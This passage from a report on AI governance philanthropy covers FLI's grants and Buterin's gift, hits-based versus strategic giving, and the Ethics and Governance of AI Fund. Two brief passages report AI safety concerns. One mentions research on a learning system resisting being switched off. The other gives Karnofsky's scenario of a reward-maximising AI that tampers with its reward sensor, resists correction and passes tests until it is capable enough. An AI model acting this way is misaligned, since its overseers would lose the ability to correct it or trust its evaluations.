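On this count, governance received about 30 percent of the $7 million, or 34 percent with the borderline projects. Most of this went to the centre, whose work was not all governance. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research on safe and beneficial* (2015) describes the grant as for "policy and technical research". If half of it paid for technical work, governance's share falls to about 20 percent. The other six governance awards make up 9 percent of the $7 million.

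These smaller grants covered a wide range of questions. Roff examined what it would mean for people to keep meaningful control of weapons that select their own targets (Kumar's *AI Researcher Heather Roff*, 2016). By late 2016 Roff had also compiled an international database of weapons with some autonomous abilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons* (2016). Asaro planned a book on who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm that neither its maker nor its owner could have predicted (Kumar's *AI Researcher Peter Asaro*, 2016).

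Kumar's *AI Researcher Michael Webb* (2016) describes the problem that Webb, a doctoral student in economics at Stanford, proposed to study. Automation may require more redistribution to support people who lose their work, but the taxes that fund it can discourage the human effort on which further technical progress depends. Webb wanted to find the best policy during the transition.

The Future of Life Institute awarded AI Impacts a small grant of $49,310. The project's leader explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) that this, together with $8,700 from FHI, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016 and leave a little for workshops and the website. The project compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers, and looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies to judge whether AI might advance in the same way.

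The two borderline projects would help funders and policymakers decide what to do, but the work they would be choosing between was largely technical. Baum proposed to map the steps by which people might build superintelligence, estimate the probability of each, and calculate how much measures such as government safety rules would help (Kumar's *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, 2016). Cotton-Barratt's model was to compare safety work that would be useful soon with work that would matter only if advanced AI took decades to arrive (Kumar's *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, 2016).

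### The Strategic AI Research Centre

Bostrom proposed to "formulate, analyze, and test" policies for advanced AI before anyone built it. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, lists the first year's results. Bostrom had written a paper on whether AI developers should share their research openly, and Toby Ord had drafted one on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a technical paper on how to stop a learning system from resisting human attempts to switch it off, attracted far more press coverage than the usual academic paper. The centre had also held two workshops, one on controlling AI and one on policies for responsible development.

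The centre produced less policy than its proposal had promised. In 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher in the programme that grew out of the centre, said the programme did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations for the near term". Most of the work was still on deciding which questions to ask. That may have been the right place to start, but a donor who expected tested regulations after three years would have been disappointed.

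The centre's more lasting result was a research group on the global politics of AI, which Carrick Flynn set up with Allan Dafoe, then at Yale. By 2018 Bostrom and Dafoe were directing the Governance of AI Program at Oxford, which Kumar describes as the main programme to have evolved from the centre. The program published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a study of China's national AI strategy, in March 2018. FLI deserves only part of the credit, because Open Philanthropy had also begun to fund Dafoe's work. The centre's list of projects also includes setting up the Leverhulme Centre, which had its own funder, so crediting each donor with everything on its grantee's list would count the same achievements several times.

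### Buterin's gift

FLI remained small for the rest of the decade. It ran a second grants round in 2018, when its yearly spending reached $3.0 million. Open Philanthropy gave it five general support grants between 2016 and 2020, totalling $726,000. One of these, for $100,000, was mainly meant to help FLI organise a call for technical research, probably for the 2018 round. By 2020 FLI's spending had fallen to $468,809, and it still paid no salaries.

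Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency, changed this in 2021 by donating Shiba Inu, a joke currency. Its promoters had sent him vast quantities unasked, to attract publicity, and its price had soared. He gave half of the donated coins to an Indian Covid-19 fund and half to FLI. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles nonprofits, puts FLI's half at $665.8 million. That fits FLI's tax filing, which shows $670.5 million in contributions for the year.

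The coins' value on paper was much higher than anyone could be sure of getting, because a large sale of a thinly traded coin drives its price down. Buterin had expected FLI to raise $10 million to $25 million at most. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported him as saying that the recipients "managed to cash out something like $500M". MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026) attributes a similar sum to FLI alone.

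FLI's accounts roughly support that figure. They show a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021, which would reduce the gift to about $540 million. FLI's *Statements of Financial Position* shows another $150.8 million in investment losses in 2022. If those losses were on coins FLI had not yet sold, the gift yielded closer to $390 million. If they were on investments FLI had bought with the proceeds, $540 million is the better estimate. Even $390 million is more than 800 times what FLI spent in 2020.

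In 2022 FLI paid out $372.7 million in grants, more than fifty times the value of the 2015 competition. By the end of 2023 it had only $1.2 million in net assets. Most of the gift had not gone to researchers. FLI says part of it serves as an endowment, and other bodies evidently hold much of that money. The Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation, had revenue of $25.0 million in 2022, according to the tax-filing database Cause IQ. Kindora, a database for fundraisers, lists another grant of $162.6 million to establish a Lightcone Foundation. It dates the grant to 2025, but FLI's grants that year totalled only $26.7 million, so 2022 is more plausible.

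Adding the $372.7 million to a total for AI governance would overstate the funding, because much of it was set aside for later use. These transfers also make FLI look like a charity with little money to anyone who sees only its 2023 balance sheet.

The gift also supported researchers. FLI announced a $25 million grants programme in 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, and established fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Its more recent institutional grants are more varied. Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* lists general support for CARMA, which researches the risks of transformative AI and promotes its findings, and money for the Talos Fellowship, which places people in European policy careers. Other recipients were a film and television producer, a faith-based initiative in Utah and a project on AI and the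 family. The share that went to research is unclear from the page, which lists only some of that year's grants and omits many that FLI made through open calls. But few of the listed recipients would have fitted the 2015 competition.

### When a grantmaker also campaigns

FLI has campaigned since its first year of grantmaking. Its summer newsletter, Future of Life Institute (2015), announced the competition's winners alongside an open letter for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons. FLI's 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems gathered more than 33,000 signatures. FLI has since called for a moratorium on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus and public support. Tegmark defended this proposal in *Superintelligence*, a debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In September 2026 FLI co-sponsored a forum in New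 York where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now spends a substantial share of its budget on campaigning. According to its *Finances*, FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, including 58 percent on grants and $5.8 million on media and outreach. The media and outreach spending alone was more than twice the annual cost of the 2015 competition.

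FLI also helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition in 2026. Aguirre is one of its co-founders, and FLI sits on the steering committee with Omidyar, a philanthropic organisation, and the Canadian research institute Mila. The coalition has more than 50 members, including Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It plans to coordinate policy work and develop campaigns with messages "proven to move people from concern to action".

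A campaign can help research. According to FLI, the 2015 open letter prompted Musk's gift, so the grant competition might not have happened without it. Campaigners also learn which questions lawmakers need answered, and can bring studies to people who don't read journals.

The difficulty arises when a grantee might reach a conclusion that the funder opposes. In 2015 FLI was paying Roff to study human control of autonomous weapons while it campaigned to ban some of them. If Roff had found such weapons acceptable, the research would have undermined FLI's campaign. There is no sign that FLI pressured Roff or anyone else. But bias can arise without pressure, because scholars who disagree with a moratorium may never apply to an organisation that demands one. Opponents of regulation can also dismiss a careful study by pointing to who paid for it.

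To protect its independence, FLI refuses money from governments, large technology companies and firms trying to build artificial general intelligence, including SpaceXAI, the AI business of its first major donor. FLI says that Buterin has no part in its decisions and that no donor influences its positions, except that Tallinn votes as one of five directors. These rules do not protect grantees who disagree with FLI from pressure by FLI itself. It has publicly promised one grantee such protection, saying that it has no editorial control over the reporting of "Unmasking AI", a project on the technology industry's power.

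Musk's gift was restricted to research, and in 2015 an expert panel chose the winners while Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, observed the process and published its criticisms. Buterin's gift left FLI free to decide how much to spend on research and how much on persuasion. An endowment also reduces FLI's need to satisfy new donors, who might otherwise have asked for scrutiny like Open Philanthropy's.

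## Two ways of choosing grants: betting on rare successes and planning for set goals

In 2015 Open Philanthropy added money to a competition in which FLI's expert panel chose the winners. A year later it explained how it meant to choose its own grants. Holden Karnofsky, who approved every grant together with Cari Tuna, called the method hits-based giving. It means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale.

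The Hewlett Foundation had been developing a different method, strategic philanthropy, since the early 2000s. In this method, a funder sets a goal, pays for a plan to reach it and measures progress. Supporters of both methods weigh the size of a benefit by the chance of achieving it, but they disagree about how much a funder needs to know before making a grant and how closely the recipient should follow a plan afterwards. Donors' answers to these questions strongly affected what they paid for in AI governance, where nobody yet knew which policies would help.

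### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky's essay, which Open Philanthropy published in April 2016, compares two imaginary grants of $1 million each. One is certain to prevent 500 early deaths, while the other has a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky considers them equally promising because multiplying each outcome by its probability gives an expected 500 deaths prevented for both.

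A funder who accepts this has no reason to prefer risk for its own sake. But Karnofsky suspected that the best grants would usually be risky, partly because donors can take chances that other institutions avoid. Donors don't have to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience, and they can wait decades for a result. Some past grants also seemed to support his view. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that helped start the Green Revolution, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

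These examples show that large successes happen, but not how often. Karnofsky admits in a footnote that failures may be missing from the record, but argues that these donors were already among the most prominent people interested in their issues, so there can't be a long list of similar donors who failed. His argument doesn't account for failed grants made by the successful donors themselves.

Karnofsky spent much of the essay on ordinary precautions that he thought would rule out the best grants. Requiring strong evidence would push a funder toward ideas that others had already paid to test. Following expert consensus would have a similar effect, because proposals that most experts like can usually find money elsewhere. Funding the early work that later changes expert opinion might be one of the most valuable things a donor can do. Karnofsky would still take it as a bad sign if no experienced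 person shared his view, but he was willing to pick a side when experts disagreed.

He was also willing to fund friends. He argued that if a few grants account for most of the good, turning away the people whose judgment he trusted most could mean losing one of those grants. Staff were supposed to tell decision-makers about personal ties and seek advice from people who had none. Open Philanthropy had published many such ties when it supported FLI's competition, but by August 2017 it had stopped doing so, and outsiders could no longer judge how well the safeguards worked.

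Karnofsky proposed relying mostly on deep knowledge of a field and the people in it, in place of strong evidence. Open Philanthropy would choose causes by their importance, their neglectedness (how little other funders were doing) and their tractability (whether more work was likely to help). Its staff would learn a cause thoroughly, or find someone they trusted who already knew it well. They would ask how much good a project could do if it fully succeeded and how much damage it could do if it was misguided, and look for the best arguments against it. Ideally the best-informed person would make the decision, because a large group with different views tends to compromise on grants that everyone can defend. Strong leaders would receive the money with few conditions attached.

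It is hard to tell whether a funder is good at betting on rare successes. Suppose a funder with good judgment makes ten grants, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of success. There is still a 35 percent chance that none will succeed. With a hundred grants that each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, it is 37 percent. A funder with good judgment could therefore have the same record as one with poor judgment for years.

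### The 2016 case for AI

Karnofsky used the three criteria to argue for making AI a priority. AI's importance depended largely on how soon transformative AI might arrive. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky estimated at least a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a chance of at least 1 percent.

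He gave little weight to surveys of experts. The survey he thought most useful implied a 10 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean), but he suspected that people had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and remaining obstacles. All three were close friends, and he warned that they were not a representative sample. Much of the case for AI therefore depended on private conversations that readers could not check, as the essay on hits-based giving had predicted some good cases would.

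A 10 percent chance was enough because the stakes were so high. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky worried about accidents and about terrorists or authoritarian rulers misusing the technology. For example, an AI system trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and to stop people from correcting it. It could pass every test until it became capable enough to do this. Karnofsky thought a global catastrophe of this kind was likely enough to matter, though not very likely.

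He also thought the subject was neglected. The few organisations trying to reduce these risks were mostly connected to effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream AI researchers. Musk had turned his attention from FLI's competition to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been Karnofsky's biggest doubt, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and early work could then easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because he now thought it might come within 20 years, and partly because researchers had identified technical problems they could already study. He was less sure about policy, because people paid to think about misuse would have a reason to draw attention to it and might provoke premature regulation. But even if the first projects failed, they would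 leave more people who understood the subject. The case for AI therefore included field-building from the start, which meant funding people, institutions and networks to create a research field.

To test these views, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not know well, and spoke to 25 of them. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but this result is less reassuring because a few prominent researchers it thought might be very sceptical declined to talk.

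In 2025 two of Open Philanthropy's leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, looked back at the forecast in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They wrote that the 10 percent estimate had felt very bold in 2016, but that some of the early views about AI progress now seemed accurate or even conservative. This supports the decision to start early, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the grants made anyone safer.

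### Strategic philanthropy and the expected-return formula

Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, is one of the best-known advocates of planning for set goals. In *Strategic Philanthropy and its Discontents*, he describes donors who state a clear goal, pursue it with an evidence-based plan, and monitor progress so that they can change course. The plan rests on a theory of change, an account of how the funded activities will lead to the intended result. Donors use measurements called indicators to check whether this is happening.

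Brest compares a strategy to a flight plan, which a pilot can draw up only after choosing a destination. He leaves that choice to the donor's interests and moral beliefs. Karnofsky's three criteria are largely a way of making it, so a funder could use them to pick a cause and then plan as Brest recommends.

Brest and his co-authors explained Hewlett's arithmetic in SSIR's *Calculated Impact*, a 2009 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (SSIR), a magazine about philanthropy and nonprofits. The formula is:

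Expected return = (benefit × probability of success × funder's share of the credit) ÷ cost

Their example is a plan to spend about $30 million over eight years on reducing corruption in Nigeria. Hewlett's staff expected that success would double the incomes of about 8 million very poor people, giving each an extra $644 a year for ten years. They put the probability of success at 25 percent and Hewlett's share of the credit at 10 percent. Multiplying 8 million by both percentages gives 200,000 people, whose extra income over the ten years would total about $1.29 billion. The expected return is about $43 for each dollar spent.

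The figure is less precise than it looks. Hewlett's money would have been less than 5 percent of the total effort, but the staff claimed 10 percent of the credit because they expected the foundation's leadership to have a wider effect. At 5 percent, the return falls to about $21. Brest and his co-authors accept that the margins of error were huge, but argue that the exercise is still useful because it makes staff think through their assumptions. The Hewlett Foundation's *Outcome Focused Grantmaking* (2012) describes the wider process as "not a formula, let alone a panacea".

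This method does not rule out grants that are unlikely to succeed. In 2014 James Wilsdon, a professor at the University of Sussex, criticised foundations including Hewlett for spending half a billion dollars on climate campaigns with, at best, a 5 to 10 percent chance of success. Brest thought the criticism missed the point because a large enough benefit justifies a large risk of failure, and Karnofsky could have made the same argument.

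Other critics objected to the planning itself. Mark Kramer had helped to popularise strategic philanthropy in 1999, but by 2014 he was disappointed with the results. Writing in SSIR with John Kania and Patty Russell, he distinguished simple, complicated and complex problems. Building a hospital counts as simple because builders know how to do it and can predict the cost. Developing a vaccine is complicated because it may take many attempts, but each attempt builds on the last and the finished formula can be used again. Improving a population's health is complex because incomes, diet, family life and many other factors affect it and one another, so a programme that works in one place may fail in the next.

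Kania, Kramer and Russell thought that detailed plans suited simple and complicated problems but misled funders about complex ones. They recommended "emergent strategy", in which a funder keeps a clear aim but revises its approach as circumstances change. Their main example was a $42 million Rockefeller Foundation programme to encourage investment with social benefits, which began in 2008 without a formal theory of change. Over four years, investors put $6 billion of new money into the field. Kania, Kramer and Russell linked three-quarters of that growth directly to Rockefeller.

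Brest replied in 2015 that funders can approach even very messy problems strategically if they relax or postpone some of the usual requirements. They can try several solutions, watch for unintended effects and develop clearer goals later. Hewlett was already doing this in cybersecurity, where it had decided to build a field of experts instead of promoting particular policies. Brest also conceded that the early funders of social movements may have done little more than support leaders they trusted. This brings his account of new and poorly understood problems close to hits-based giving.

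Nobody has shown which method does more good. One response to Brest in SSIR objected that he offered no evidence that strategy makes philanthropy more effective, and quoted his admission that an experiment to test this would be difficult to design. Karnofsky's historical examples do not settle the question either.

### One think-tank grant under both methods

In an invented example, a think tank asks for $1 million over two years to design a law requiring AI companies to report dangerous faults to the government. A strategic funder might set the goal of getting the law passed within five years. Its theory of change would start with a study of accident reporting in aviation, followed by a draft law, meetings with congressional staff, a sponsor and a vote. The indicators might be a published draft after nine months and a sponsor after two years.

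The funder then estimates the return. The first row of the table below covers only ordinary accidents that the law would help prevent. The other two cover the small chance that a report gives warning of a global catastrophe.

| What the law prevents | Benefit | Probability | Funder's share of the credit | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accidents | $500 million | 10% | 20% | $10 |
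| A global catastrophe | $1 trillion | 0.1% | 20% | $200 |
| A global catastrophe, with a lower probability | $1 trillion | 0.001% | 20% | $2 |

A funder following Karnofsky's advice would pay close attention to the catastrophe, because it is the best plausible case. At a probability of one in a thousand, it counts for twenty times as much as all the ordinary accidents, but at one in a hundred thousand, it counts for only a fifth as much. A strategic funder could include the catastrophe too, but the indicators would not help settle which probability was right. For example, if the law gained a sponsor in Congress, that would show it had become more likely to pass, but not that it would prevent a disaster.

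When investigating the grant, the strategic funder would also mainly test the plan, while the hits-based funder would want to know whether the think tank's director had an unusual understanding of the problem and whether anyone else would pay. If satisfied on both points, the hits-based funder would probably offer general support.

Now suppose that after eighteen months no member of Congress wants to sponsor the law, but several insurers want to require fault reports from the AI companies they cover. A director with general support can turn to the insurers at once. With a strategic grant, the funder would first have to agree to a new goal, as Brest would expect a good programme officer to do. But if the director has stopped working hard, the strategic funder will notice when the draft is late, while the hits-based funder may not find out until the grant is up for renewal.

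Open Philanthropy estimates returns where it has better data. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, explains that its staff in those areas often multiply a grant's yearly benefit by the number of years and the chance of success, then divide by the cost. If other funders contribute, Open Philanthropy claims only part of the credit. This formula is close to Hewlett's. Staff also record predictions about their grants, and a review of about 1,000 predictions found them slightly optimistic. Events that staff had given a 40 percent chance happened about 35 percent of the time. Such checks work for events that happen often enough to count, such as vaccine trials.

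### When achieving the goal might do harm

The calculations so far assume that a failed grant loses only the money spent on it. Luke Muehlhauser, who directed Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, explained in 2020 that this assumption was unsafe because of what he called sign uncertainty. A funder facing it does not know whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes international politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

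Open Philanthropy illustrated the effect with a $1 million grant that has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of producing nothing. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 per unit. If the chance of producing nothing is instead 40 percent, and there is a 20 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000.

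The chance of a good result is still 40 percent in the second case, twice the chance of a bad one. Without any risk of harm, the chance of success would have to fall from 40 percent to 20 percent to double the cost. If the chance of harm rose to 40 percent, the grant would have no expected benefit. A hits-based funder can therefore accept many grants that achieve nothing, but far fewer that might do harm.

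This makes research more valuable, because it may show which goals are worth pursuing. Suppose a $400,000 study could reveal in advance whether the $1 million grant would do harm. The funder would cancel the grant in the 20 percent of cases where it would, so it would spend an average of $1.2 million, made up of $400,000 for the study and an average of $800,000 for the grant. The expected benefit would return to 40 units, at a cost of $30,000 each instead of $50,000 without the study. Real research seldom gives such a definite answer, but even a partial answer can be worth paying for.

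Training people has a similar advantage. If licensing turns out to be a mistake, a campaign for a licensing law is wasted or even harmful, but someone who has spent three years studying AI policy can change their mind and work on something else. In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate policy goals, because his views on their effects were still changing too much. Open Philanthropy concentrated on research, training and advice for governments, and supported a few goals it had come to trust, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems work as intended. Without a settled list, it could not have planned its whole programme as Brest recommends.

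Research and training can also do harm. Karnofsky had already worried in 2016 that people paid to study misuse might provoke bad regulation, and a new expert may campaign for the wrong law. Open Philanthropy was betting that better-informed people would do more good than harm on average. That is a reasonable bet, but the net effect could still be harmful.

### The Nunn-Lugar Act: a hit or a plan?

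Muehlhauser began the 2020 account with the Nunn-Lugar Act, the 1991 law that paid for securing and dismantling Soviet nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons when it began to break up. Senator Nunn later said that a report funded by the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had an "astounding effect", and that he and Lugar built a consensus in the Senate within three to four weeks. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the report, stayed after a briefing to draft the law with the senators' staff.

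The result was certainly large enough to count as a hit. A task force and a report must have cost very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars the law provided, and no foundation could have planned the timing of the Soviet collapse. In other ways the case does not fit Karnofsky's description. The idea was neither strange nor unpopular. Dick Cheney, then the US defence secretary, was making a similar point, that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. By the time Carter met the senators, the chance of success was probably much better than one in ten.

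The effort also had something like a plan, since the task force had a defined purpose, preventing proliferation, and Carnegie's president took its findings directly to people who could write a law. But the decisive work took weeks, too short for the cycle of targets and reviews that strategic philanthropy usually involves. Brest quotes advice on funding advocacy from the political scientist Steven Teles and a co-author that describes the case better. They advise donors to judge whether an organisation can react quickly to unexpected opportunities, and to worry less about its plan. Carnegie and MacArthur had experts ready when such an opportunity came.

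How much credit the foundations deserve depends on how soon the senators, who were already working on a similar scheme, would have acted without the report. In such cases, Open Philanthropy's health staff estimate how much sooner a grant made something happen. According to Hickman, they assume five years unless they have a reason to choose another figure. If Congress would have passed much the same law six months later anyway, the report's effect was to bring the law forward by six months, not to eliminate 7,600 warheads. Six months could have mattered a great deal while the Soviet state was falling apart, but it is a far smaller achievement than the one usually described.

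### MacArthur's exit from nuclear security

MacArthur continued to fund nuclear security for another three decades. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, its earlier support came to $460 million, and it gave another $100 million between 2015 and 2020 through a "Big Bet", a large programme with a set goal and a time limit. The programme aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials needed for nuclear weapons.

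The MacArthur Foundation hired the consultants ORS Impact to test the plan, and they reported their findings in *Nuclear Challenges* (2020). According to the foundation, their task was to assess whether the theory of change was adequate to reach the goals and whether opportunities for progress remained in the time available. Political conditions had worsened since the programme began, notably when the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. The foundation's staff wrote in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that they "did not see a line of sight" to the goals within the programme's timeframe. At the end of 2020 the foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work after a final $30 million in grants.

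The evaluation was probably not the only reason. MacArthur had a new president, and its lead nuclear officer had left. The programme was also designed to be temporary. Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding* reports that all four Big Bets launched under the previous president had ended or were about to end. But the foundation did cite the lack of a path to its goals as one reason.

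That reason supports ending the uranium and plutonium programme more than leaving the whole field. The consultants had tested one theory of change over a short period. Other nuclear work could have remained worthwhile even if that plan had failed, just as the experts behind the 1991 report became valuable because of an event that no plan included. Suppose a major opportunity for arms control arises once every 15 years on average, with the same chance each year. The chance of one arising during a five-year programme is then only about 29 percent. A review after five quiet years would therefore provide little evidence about the value of being ready for a later opportunity.

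A hits-based funder might have stayed, but that could have been a mistake. Funders can keep a failing programme going indefinitely by arguing that the opportunity hasn't come yet, while the money could be doing more good elsewhere. MacArthur's method forced it to make a decision and explain it in public. Funders of AI governance face the same choice, because they too are paying for expertise that may matter most in a crisis whose timing nobody can predict.

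### Open Philanthropy's strategy in 2025

By 2025 Open Philanthropy had more specific aims for its AI grants. Berger and Oehlsen divide the work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means knowing what the most advanced AI systems can do, for example by testing whether they could help someone design a biological weapon. Safeguards are the technical methods and policies that make the worst outcomes less likely. Capacity means having enough trained people and effective organisations to do both, and work on it includes fellowships, courses and career advice.

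This looks more like strategic philanthropy than the 2020 account, in which Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals to offer. The three parts form a rough theory of change, in which trained people discover dangers and then develop ways to prevent them. Berger and Oehlsen's examples of valuable work also include specific proposals to make large AI developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53. Open Philanthropy had not funded everything on their list, and it remained sceptical of some other regulation.

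Berger and Oehlsen's published strategy still lacks two of Brest's requirements: a date or target for reducing catastrophic risk, and indicators that would let an outsider measure progress. They describe an "iterative approach" in which Open Philanthropy tries several theories of change and adapts as it learns. This fits what Kania, Kramer and Russell call emergent strategy, which Brest allows for when a problem is still hard to define.

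Open Philanthropy has also continued to fund people who disagree with each other. One grantee found that AI models could help people with little or no laboratory training to develop new pathogens. Another, the policy research organisation RAND, found that the models then available did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Funding both makes sense for a funder that is still unsure how large the danger is, though one committed to a single theory of change might consider one of the grants a waste.

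MacArthur ended its nuclear work because an evaluation found that it would miss its goal. Open Philanthropy's programme cannot receive that kind of finding because it has no set targets. The lack of targets also makes it difficult for outsiders to show that the strategy is failing.

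## Foundation money for AI ethics and the public interest, 2017 to 2022

In January 2017, a group of technology donors and foundations announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, with $27 million for universities and civil society groups. Like Open Philanthropy's AI governance funding, the fund had no set targets. Five years later, its evaluators had to reconstruct its theory of change because nobody had written one down.

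These donors had different concerns from Open Philanthropy and wanted research on the AI that people already encountered in news feeds, lending and the courts. The MacArthur and Ford foundations funded similar work at AI Now and Data & Society, two research groups in New York. In Europe, foundations set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 and the European AI Fund in 2020.

### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

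LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and the arts, added $5 million (Omidyar Network, 2017). The investor Jim Pallotta and the Hewlett Foundation, which also ran a cybersecurity programme, each pledged $1 million. The Miami Foundation held the money as fiscal sponsor.

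The donors chose two "anchor" institutions, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab. Joi Ito, the Media Lab's director, said they wanted "a dynamic network" instead of a new institution, according to MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*. The anchors, which would receive most of the fund's money, would also help run it, because the governing board was to be made up of leaders from the foundations and both anchors.

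People worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe had not yet split into separate camps. Johnson (2017) noted in *LinkedIn and eBay Founders Launch $27 Million Fund to Tackle AI Ethics* that the fund's board planned to take advice from Max Tegmark of FLI, and that Hoffman had helped create OpenAI in 2015.

In July 2017 the fund announced its first grants, worth $7.6 million. The anchors received $5.9 million of this and seven other groups shared $1.7 million. The work was to begin with three topics:

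- **Media and information quality** covered the algorithms that decide what people read, such as Facebook's news feed.
- **Social and criminal justice** covered software like the COMPAS risk scores, which can make biased data look objective.
- **Autonomous vehicles** seem out of place beside the other two. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance AI Fund funnels $7.6M to Harvard, MIT*, a reposted news article, justifies the choice by the large effect that access to transport has on people's chances in life. The Media Lab was also already studying the moral choices that such cars would face.

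The fund did not announce how much each of the seven groups would receive. The totals below cover all the money each group received from the fund up to 2022. They come from *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022), which the Miami Foundation commissioned. The descriptions of the work come from Omidyar Network's first-round announcement (2017).

| Group | First-round work | Total from the fund |
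|---|---|---|
| AI Now, New York | Bias, data collection and healthcare | $662,000 |
| ITS Rio, Rio de Janeiro | AI in Brazil and Latin America, and a symposium on inclusion | $280,021 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge | How to make AI decisions interpretable, as new EU data law seemed to require | $252,291 |
| Access Now, Brussels | Practical guidelines on the same EU law | $200,000 |
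| Data & Society, New York | The hidden human labour in AI systems | $200,000 |
| FAT ML, hosted by Cornell | A research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency | $166,714 |
| Digital Asia Hub, Hong Kong | Workshops and case studies on AI in Asia | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,861,026** |

The total is about $160,000 more than the $1.7 million of the first round, so these groups received little afterwards. The terms were also short compared with the ten years of funding the Leverhulme Trust had just given the Cambridge centre. John Bracken of the Knight Foundation said every grant had "deliverables planned for the next twelve months".

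### How the fund chose and what the grants bought

The fund's director, Tim Hwang, had led Google's global public policy on AI, according to a biography from the Skoll Foundation. A steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote, advised on choosing grantees. Its members wanted to decide quickly and without much formality, which Etulain and colleagues call a "Silicon Valley mindset".

The fund gave $23.3 million to 39 grantees. The two anchors received $14.5 million in annual grants, and another $8.1 million went to groups that Hwang or the anchors found through their own networks. The fund awarded only $750,000, or 3 percent, through an open contest, held in 2019 for projects on AI and the news. By contrast, FLI had awarded its whole first round through an open competition two years before the fund began.

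Informal selection favoured people the organisers already knew. Harvard programmes other than the Berkman Klein Center received $1.3 million, which brought the combined share of Harvard and MIT to 68 percent. Hwang also received money from the fund for a 2021 conference on disinformation. Etulain and colleagues list $400,000 for him and $400,000 for the University of Texas at Austin, but the fund's overall total allows for little more than half of that $800,000. They do not explain how the fund handled the conflict of interest.

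The grantees produced more than 250 publications and about 20 software tools. In a random sample of 45 academic works, the evaluators found that a third had at least 100 citations and nearly a third had five or fewer. Fourteen grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and ten linked their work to a specific change in policy or practice. Seven grantees, which had received $1.4 million in total, reported nothing beyond their papers or prototypes.

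Most of these claims come from the grantees. The evaluators interviewed 30 people, 25 of whom worked for grantees, and only eight of the 37 organisations they surveyed replied. Some of the claims are much easier to believe than others:

- The Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000, developed a test for bias that Amazon built into its software for customers. Amazon publicly credited the Oxford paper.
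- AI Now promoted algorithmic impact assessments, in which a public agency examines the likely effects of an automated system. Canada's government adopted the practice while AI Now was working on it, which is suggestive but does not show who persuaded whom.
- Mozilla, which received $250,000, said its fellows had contributed to decisions by Twitter and Pinterest to ban political advertising. It admitted that direct attribution was difficult, and the companies had many other critics.

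The clearest legal changes came from campaigners. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union received $500,000 and hired a lawyer to work on face surveillance. Its campaign contributed to eight local bans on government use of the technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, received $235,000. It helped argue that defendants should be able to examine DNA-analysis software used as evidence against them, and a court ordered the software's maker to show its code to the defence. Yet advocacy groups received about 5 percent of the fund's money, while academic institutions received 80 percent.

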